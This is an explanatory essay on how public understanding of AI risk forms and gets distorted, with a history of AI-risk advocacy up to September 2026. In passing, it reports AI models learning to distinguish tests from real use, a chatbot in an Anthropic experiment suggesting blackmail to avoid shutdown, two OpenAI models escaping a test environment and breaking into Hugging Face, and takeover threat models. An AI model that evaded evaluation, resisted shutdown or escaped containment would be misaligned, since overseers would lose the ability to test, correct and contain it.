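# How the public comes to understand AI risk, and how that understanding is distorted

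## AI risk and how people judge dangers they have not met

AI risk is the range of possible harms from artificial intelligence. At one end are immediate harms, which AI already causes or could soon cause, such as job loss, misinformation, discrimination and fraud. At the other is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Public beliefs about these dangers matter because voters, consumers and officials act on them, and very few can check whether they are true. Research on how such beliefs form predates concern about AI. Psychologists, legal scholars and risk researchers developed most of its vocabulary by studying epidemics, nuclear power stations and toxic waste.

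The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review initiated by governments at a 2023 summit and guided by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from a chatbot inventing a fact to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. There are documented cases of harm from AI-generated media, but the evidence for dangers that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical arguments.

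In rough outline, the argument for existential risk is that companies are trying to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. They train their systems instead of writing them line by line, and they understand the inner workings poorly, so a system could end up pursuing something its makers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it. It could harm people without hating them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that human bodies consist of useful matter and that people depend on many more resources nearby, which a machine might use for something else.

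In a slower version, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over one institution after another without any single system seizing control. Some experts call loss of control implausible and others find it likely enough to worry about, according to a summary of the safety report by the security association ASIS International. The report itself concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas.

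### Why most people have to rely on others

People learn a good deal about ordinary dangers from direct experience, though not always the right lesson. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) observe in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that driving tends to reassure people, while a tornado or a flood tends to alarm them. Nobody has lived through a takeover by a superintelligence, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how often one happens. AI companies also hold much of the relevant information and have incentives not to share it.

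Experts' estimates of AI risk vary too widely to give the public much guidance. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their p(doom), meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often extinction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.9%, while that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is less than 0.01%. Some of that gap may come from definitions, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a permanent loss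 of power.

Experts also disagree about which AI risks deserve the most attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each pick three worries for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Only 26.8% of them picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

People judge dangers they have not met by relying on others. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argue in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that nearly all beliefs about risk form this way, because gathering information takes time and effort, and most people investigate little or nothing themselves and trust selected others. They see nothing irrational in this, since someone who has never tested the tap water still has to decide whether to drink it. But a borrowed belief is only as good as its source and the route by which it arrived, and it can be distorted along the way.

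### Framing, agenda-setting and elite cues

Framing is presenting a matter so that some aspects stand out, and a framing effect is the resulting change in judgment. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the classic demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option, A, and 28% chose the gamble.

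Another 155 people read the same story with the programmes described by how many people would die. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time only 22% chose C, the certain option, and 78% chose the gamble. Yet C is the same as A, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and D is the same gamble as B, which saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so a lack of education does not explain it.

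Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts slightly less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. When the options are described as deaths, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths.

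In the disease problem, the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. A forecaster could do the same with AI by describing a 5% chance of extinction as a 95% chance of survival. But most framing in public debate is emphasis framing, in which a speaker selects some facts and leaves others out. The usual definition comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. One of its examples is a survey question about AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

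Entman also used the disease problem as an example and drew no sharp line between the two kinds of framing, but their effects should be judged differently. A person who switches from A to D has been inconsistent, while someone who changes their mind after hearing about public health may simply have learned something relevant. Emphasis becomes a problem when the facts left out would have changed the answer, and people can disagree about which facts those are. Suppose three framings of an issue produce 40%, 50% and 60% approval. Entman thought it futile to look for the public's real opinion among such figures, because everybody would first have to agree on which framing was the most accurate and complete.

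The survey of AI researchers ran into this difficulty. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it worded the question four ways, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is a good answer to the charge that one phrase produced the result, but it does not really address Dietterich's complaint, since all four wordings were about extinction or something like it.

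Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people think are important. It concerns how much attention an issue gets, whereas framing concerns how the issue is presented, although AURA Lab, a university research group, notes that scholars disagree about where the boundary lies. Kasperson and colleagues cite research in which people's estimates of the main causes of death reflected how much coverage each cause received. Coverage of AI risks varies by outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning US outlets reported most on malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning ones reported most on socioeconomic and environmental risks.

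An elite cue is a signal from a trusted expert, politician or party that people use in place of judging a matter themselves. In 2023, for example, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites that statement along with two estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, put it at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10% to 25%. People who cannot follow the technical argument can still see who is worried. Relying on such cues is sensible if the source knows the subject and has no reason to mislead, but it is little help when elites disagree, since someone who trusts the AI researcher Yann LeCun receives the opposite cue.

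### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why the size of the reaction to a danger does not follow from the size of the physical harm. The radiation from the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania would probably kill nobody, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. Over the same years the public took little interest in indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt, though the deaths they caused were well documented.

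Their answer was the social amplification of risk, which, despite its name, means the strengthening or weakening of a risk signal as media, institutions and groups pass it on. An event or a report sends out signals, which pass through what they call stations: the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, journalists, activist groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues. At each station people filter the signals, because nobody can attend to everything. They interpret what remains, use mental shortcuts to fill gaps, attach their own values and compare their reading with that of people around them. Then they decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it, and some follow through. They pass on a new message that emphasizes parts of the old one and leaves out others.

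People worry more about a danger when they receive a lot of information about it, or when that information is dramatic, whether or not it is accurate. Open disputes among experts also tend to increase concern if people already fear the danger, because the disputes make it seem that nobody understands it.

A second stage begins when society responds. The response depends heavily on an event's "signal value", meaning what the event appears to foretell. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause a great deal because it suggests worse to come. Kasperson and colleagues include among the events likely to have this effect the resignation of regulators or company officials "in conscience", which leads the public to think managers are hiding something. AI is very unfamiliar,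 so the framework would predict strong reactions to small incidents.

The effects then spread outward. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, rival French producers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%. Reactions can even change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

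The framework's creators called it fledgling and did not claim that it could predict which risks would grow. Some laboratory evidence fits its account of transmission. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk. Research for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2001) found the framework useful for raising questions but too crude about the media. It also found that the public did not passively receive messages. People combined news with personal experience and local knowledge, and they used the media with some sophistication. They have less of that experience to draw on for existential risk from AI, which may leave them more easily swayed by media messages.

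### How a belief feeds on itself

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more it is repeated, whether or not it is true. It is named after the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily. Kuran and Sunstein linked this heuristic to two social processes.

They explain the processes with residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. In the informational process, suppose A, B and C become convinced that the dump is spreading cancer. D has no information of her own, reasons that her friends cannot all be wrong, and sincerely comes to believe it too. In the reputational process, suppose only A and B are convinced. C has doubts but hides them and agrees, because he does not want to look stupid or callous. D then counts three alarmed neighbours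 and becomes alarmed herself, although C's honest opinion would have calmed her, and the next person to arrive counts four.

The real Love Canal followed this course, in Kuran and Sunstein's account. A chemical company had put more than 21,000 tons of waste into the canal before houses were built around it. In 1978 frightening newspaper stories prompted a resident, Lois Gibbs, to organise petitions and protests. New York State moved 239 families, President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more in 1980, and Congress passed a law setting aside $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites. Scientists who urged caution were accused of a cover-up. Yet on Kuran and Sunstein's reading of the evidence in 1999, nobody had shown that the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

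A cascade can spread a true claim as well as a false one. D would have reasoned the same way if the dump had been lethal. Some people nevertheless use the term to mean a mass error. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, who in *Availability Cascades* calls the idea the most important he has met in 20 years, introduces it with a quotation about politicians who frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins. But Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns which set off cascades often do good by rousing the public to long-neglected problems, and they count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that the large audience for an AI researcher's resignation in September 2026 is no evidence that the warning was right. The size of the audience is also no evidence that the warning was wrong.

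Cascades can also make people less worried about a danger. People across a whole nation may come to think their environment is clean merely because everyone else seems to think so. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a worried person who pretends to be untroubled because a prominent newspaper columnist has dismissed the danger and she fears what he or she could do to her career. If enough people do the same, they note, most of a society may dismiss a grave risk.

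### Four forms of distortion

Distortion here means that something other than evidence, such as a false report, a slanted question or a hidden sponsor, changes what people believe about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues would object to the word, because they held that social experience is part of what risk is, so there is no "true" risk to set against a "distorted" one. The definition avoids most of that dispute because it depends on where a belief came from, not on how far it is from a correct figure. A definition based on accuracy would be hard to apply to AI, since nobody knows the correct figure. Under this definition, a person can reach a true belief through distortion, or a false one through honest evidence. Trusting others is not in itself distortion, because the word of an informed, independent witness is evidence, although repeating it adds no further evidence.

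The plainest form of distortion is false content. Studies presented to Congress in early 1979 reported very high rates of miscarriage and disease at Love Canal, but within two years other researchers had thoroughly discredited them. The public can also be falsely reassured without anyone lying. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could honestly announce that a model had passed its safety tests even though the tests had missed a dangerous capability.

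Emphasis can mislead people even when every statement is true. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned about a pesticide called EDB in food and groundwater. The agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on what the public already feared. People heard about cancer from tainted food but not about exposure through the air, so they had reason to worry only about the food. The survey of AI researchers can be reported just as selectively. An alarmed writer can accurately report the mean, 16.2%, while a relaxed one can accurately report the median, 5%.

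Hiding the source of a message misleads people even when the message is accurate and complete, because people discount what interested parties tell them. Kasperson and colleagues contrast a group of Nobel laureates, whose message may be seen as credible, with a nuclear industry press release, whose impartiality people doubt. If the industry secretly pays a scientist to deliver the press release, the audience will not know to discount it. An AI company could use this method to reassure the public, or a campaign group could use it to alarm them.

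The last form is a false appearance of agreement, which can arise without anyone intending it. The website BroBible, covering the researcher survey in *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, wrote that according to more than 1,500 researchers there is a 5% chance of extinction, as if they had agreed on a number. AI systems can now give the same impression. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Kauk thinks it unlikely that these are independent judgments. They more plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by how companies train the models. A person who asks several chatbots will get similar figures and may take them for a consensus, which would calm someone who had feared 50% and frighten someone who had assumed zero.

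A person's own circle can mislead them in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event at Harvard University put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before it began. The attendees had chosen to come, and the question differed a little from the researchers' version, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Someone who judged by that audience would still have thought such fears were normal, while someone in an equally unrepresentative group of sceptics would have thought they were unusual.

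Finding out how often any of this happens with AI takes several kinds of evidence, because no single kind is enough. Historical records show when a warning spread and who spread it, and a case study can follow one episode closely, but neither shows what would have happened otherwise. Content analysis measures what the news contained, but as Entman warned, finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Polls record only how people answered a particular wording on a particular day. Experiments on AI messages can establish cause because readers are randomly assigned to different versions, though they usually test a single message over a short time. Spending records show who paid for a campaign, but not whether it worked or whether its claims were true. Past leaders have exploited fear, which proves that it can be done but not that anyone is doing it now.

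## From philosophy and online forums to a mass audience, 1965 to summer 2026

People imagined machines replacing them long before computers existed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the writer Samuel Butler, who raised the possibility in 1863, and the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which a robot rebellion ends in human extinction. The argument behind today's warnings comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War.

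Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

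### What later writers dropped from Good's argument

Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he did not mean the paper mainly as a warning. The filmmaker James Barrat thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind, and that Good believed only better thinking could save people from them. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat also complains that writers who quote the famous passage almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition about docility. He overstates this a little for the condition, which Scientific American printed for general readers in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

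When the University of Cambridge announced a new research centre in 2012, it left out Good's warning. It also misquoted him, changing the last invention people "need ever make" to the last they "will ever make", and said the paper had appeared in the magazine New Scientist, when it had come out in a volume called *Advances in Computers*. The university then contrasted Good, who thought the machine would save humanity, with modern thinkers who feared it might do the opposite, so readers of the announcement could not have known that Good had seen the danger too.

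By then Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note he wrote in 1998, when an engineers' society gave him an award, he said he now suspected that "survival" in the first sentence of his paper should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and for more than a decade almost nobody knew that his view had changed. Barrat learned of the note only after Good's death in 2009, when Good's former assistant gave him a copy.

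### Mailing lists, summits and forums

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, brought Good's argument to a wider audience in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, notes that Vinge explored the consequences further than Good had, including the "physical extinction of the human race". The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a much happier outcome and dated the singularity to 2045. Neither version had much academic standing. In a 2003 book, the Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

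Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known advocate of shutting down AI development, began by trying to build a superintelligence. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and according to Timelines Wiki, its official mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and began working to make it safe, though Burden could not establish exactly when.

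Its early public events mixed hope and fear. In April 2006 Yudkowsky posted a press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, to an online mailing list. It advertised a free one-day event with Kurzweil as keynote speaker and the investor Peter Thiel, whose hedge fund was a co-sponsor, as a moderator. In the release, Kurzweil predicted that civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. A Stanford organiser said that some people were working to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous. The Summit became an annual conference, which the institute handed to Singularity University when it dropped "Singularity" from its own name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Timelines Wiki describes the following decade as one in which AI safety separated from transhumanism, the movement to improve humans through technology.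 People who continued to warn about AI largely stopped promoting the paradise that had originally accompanied the warning.

Most of the detailed argument took place online. Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, which started in November 2006, became the basis of LessWrong, a forum where participants developed much of the field's vocabulary. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, presents the blog as outreach by the Oxford institute where he worked, but according to Timelines Wiki, the economist Robin Hanson started it. Hanson was a research associate of the institute, so the two accounts differ mainly in whom they credit.

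### Oxford and Cambridge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded that institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, in 2005. Sandberg warns that his history of it is neither unbiased nor complete, but documents from the time support some of it. He recalls that in the early years AI was a worry but not yet a core research topic. The 2006 press release fits this, since the question it listed for Bostrom was whether superintelligence would help *reduce* existential risks, such as wars fought with nanotechnology. Sandberg also recalls that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general in 2009, but the chapter on AI got "out of hand" and became a book of its own.

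The institute gave the subject a base at Oxford, but at first little else. It had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they felt they had to write papers that ordinary academics would recognise as proper work.

At Cambridge, concern about AI spread through personal contact. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early funder of the movement, met the philosopher Huw Price by chance and told him that in pessimistic moments he considered an AI accident a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price was impressed that someone with "his feet so firmly on the ground in the industry" took the matter seriously. This was an elite cue, though Price then looked into the subject himself. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, and in 2012 the three announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Rees now thought such dangers deserved investigation, though he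 had not necessarily changed his mind about the singularity, since the centre would also study other technologies.

Some journalists compared the Cambridge centre's subject to the Terminator films. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots taking over the world* (2012) described it as robots taking over "Terminator style", and Higher Ed Dive repeated another outlet's phrase, "Terminator studies". The machines in those films set out to exterminate people, but the Singularity Institute had dismissed "robot rebellion" as science fiction and argued that the danger was indifference. Price made the same point in the Cambridge announcement with the example of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans hate them. Journalists had this explanation in their source material, but some used the film comparison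 instead. There was also little to report on yet. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a forum post written some nine months later, the founders announced the centre before they had a physical site or long-term funding.

### 2014 and 2015: the book and the famous names

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) collected arguments that he and others had developed over the previous decade. One was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. Another was that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources. In his best-known illustration, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory.

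Burden explains why Bostrom thought that asking the machine to make a million paperclips and then stop would fail. The machine could never be certain that it had made exactly a million, so it would keep recounting them and would have a reason to convert the planet into counting equipment. Bostrom's point was that goals that sound safe can still go wrong in unforeseen ways. But the example is easy to mock, and people who hear only the first half may think that a more carefully worded instruction would solve the problem.

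The first big newspaper warning of 2014 appeared on 1 May, slightly before the book. In The Independent, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell used a new Johnny Depp film, *Transcendence*, as the occasion to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever. They complained that hardly anyone researched the problem outside four small non-profit institutes.

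Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, one of the four institutes, as the Faculty of Philosophy, University of Cambridge (2014), noted a few days later. Tegmark had also just co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes under the article listed university posts, books and prizes but not these ties, so readers would probably have taken the article as the view of four eminent outsiders. Nobody had paid them to hold these opinions, and people often join boards because they already agree. Still, part of what looked like fresh support for the institutes came from people who advised or ran them.

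Hawking was much more famous than Russell, but Russell had co-written a leading AI textbook, so his concern made it harder to say that nobody who understood AI was worried. Many other AI researchers were unpersuaded, including the prominent researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Sandberg recalls that such scepticism was one reason his own colleagues began publishing regularly at AI conferences.

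Elon Musk brought Bostrom's conclusion to people who would never read the book. In August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He gave no argument in any of these remarks. IBTimes UK wrote in *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence 'Potentially More Dangerous Than Nukes'* that the book "involves a robot uprising". That is close to the opposite of the paperclip story, in which the AI is indifferent to people, and Musk's demon comparison also wrongly suggests malice.

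Burden says the publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and its first round of grants included $1.8 million for researchers at Bostrom's institute. The same year, Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI, whose stated purpose included safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, then became the largest donor in the field. Its grants included $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, £13.3 million to Bostrom's institute in 2018 and $55 million over five years for a policy centre in Washington in 2019. Little of this money was meant for reaching the public. Donors were paying for researchers and policy specialists who could persuade other researchers and officials.

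### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Until then, most people knew about advanced AI only from films and from what others told them. ChatGPT let anyone type a question and get a fluent answer, so people could see for themselves what AI could do. They still depended on others to tell them whether those abilities would lead to the dangers in Bostrom's book, and within four months a great many people were offering answers.

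The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause.

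The letter also covered immediate harms, with questions about whether machines should flood the media with propaganda or automate away all the jobs. These parts were repeated less often. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticise existential-risk arguments, quote its passages about "nonhuman minds" and losing control of civilisation. They also describe the request as a six-month pause in training AI systems, but the proposed pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so most AI work could have continued.

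Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for Time a week later, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and international tracking of the chips used for them. He argued that countries should be willing to enforce the ban by bombing a rogue data centre. Critics focused on the air strikes, often without mentioning the international agreement the strikes were meant to enforce. The next day a reporter read the prediction of universal death to the White House press secretary, and people in the room laughed.

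Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at, because he had done much of the work on neural networks that made ChatGPT possible. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had left Google and partly regretted his life's work. He had not signed the pause letter and had no detailed plan to offer, but he had changed his mind about how soon the danger might come. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he no longer did. Hinton objected the same day to the suggestion that he had left to criticise Google. He said that the company had acted very responsibly, and that he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how doing so would affect it. His actual reason makes a worse story than a scientist resigning to denounce his employer, but it is arguably stronger evidence of sincere worry about the technology, since he had no quarrel with the company.

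On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the 22-word extinction statement mentioned earlier. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman and Amodei had not signed the pause letter. Signing a statement that reducing the risk should be a "global priority" was much easier than signing a request for their companies to stop.

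The statement worked because it was short, but that was also its main weakness. People who disagreed about how AI might kill everyone, how soon, how probably and what to do about it could all sign the same sentence. It was therefore good evidence that many experts took extinction seriously, but no evidence that they agreed on anything else. People also repeated it almost unchanged, because there was so little to cut. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. They also report critics' complaint that such talk takes attention and resources away from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies.

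### From persuading institutions to addressing the public

By the end of 2023 the older strategy had partly succeeded. Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and people from the movement had jobs in laboratories, universities and governments. But AI companies were building more powerful systems faster than before. In January 2024 MIRI announced it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Bostrom's institute closed that April after years of conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

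The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Yet one group's research found that the public still ranked it lowest among their concerns about AI. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, decided that there was now plenty of research but too few people explaining it. Some organisations began paying popular video creators to do so.

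Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for this larger audience, and it became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, and that people should stop the race to superintelligence by international agreement. The title leaves out the condition about current techniques and understanding, much as many quotations of Good left out his condition. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the title themselves, and they state the condition in the book. But many more people will see the title than read the book, and some of them will conclude that the two men think a safe superintelligence is impossible.

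In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Public consent was therefore a condition of going ahead, whereas the pause letter had appealed to laboratories and governments. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the extinction statement, did not. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, which shows that the idea had spread far beyond specialists but not that most of the public agreed with it.

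*The AI Doc* (2026), a documentary about whether AI will end in catastrophe, took the debate to cinemas. Its makers interviewed people who expect the worst, people who are hopeful, and company leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that its trailer, which features Ladish prominently, had 5.8 million views on YouTube. That figure doesn't measure what viewers came to believe, and those who watched only the trailer heard a few of the most striking lines and little of the argument.

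Addressing the public required plainer language. Ladish told a gathering of video creators that terms such as "recursive self-improvement", roughly Good's intelligence explosion, mean nothing to most people. He had practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that they became interested when he said "I think we might all die". That statement honestly summarises his opinion, but listeners hear the conclusion before any of the reasons.

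Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, gave a more worrying example. Hardly anyone watched his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but he chose it because of how people reacted, not because it was the main finding.

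The movement also gained allies who did not share all its fears. Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a separate declaration of AI policy priorities that included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. People can support both goals without expecting extinction, so a newspaper reader who saw those names together could easily overestimate how many of them expected it.

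### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This is essentially Good's argument, but the people making it now expected the process to begin in their own workplaces. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to do so.

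The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Altman did not sign, but OpenAI endorsed the letter, and he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to pace itself. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) linked the letter and Altman's comment to an incident OpenAI had disclosed the week before, in which two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share code.

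*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. The signatories were about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. They were a small minority but unusually senior, and many of those who did not sign may have agreed with the letter, never seen it or worried about their jobs.

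Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, points out that it asks for preparation for a possible slowdown, not for a slowdown now. He also notes that it avoids spelling out the full existential threat, so people could sign without accepting any particular view of it. Many readers saw a simpler version. ABC7 Chicago's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* in AI development (2026), a CNN report, began by saying that the employees had urged the government to slow the pace of development. AFP said that they wanted help slowing the release of the most advanced models, although it also quoted the actual request. The headline does fit some of the signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment on the letter's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". But someone who thought a slowdown premature could have signed the letter in good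 conscience, and would have been surprised by news reports that they had called for one.

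## The September 2026 resignation and why it spread

On the evening of 8 September 2026, six weeks after the employees' letter, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. In the first of seven posts, he said bluntly what the letter had avoided spelling out, writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

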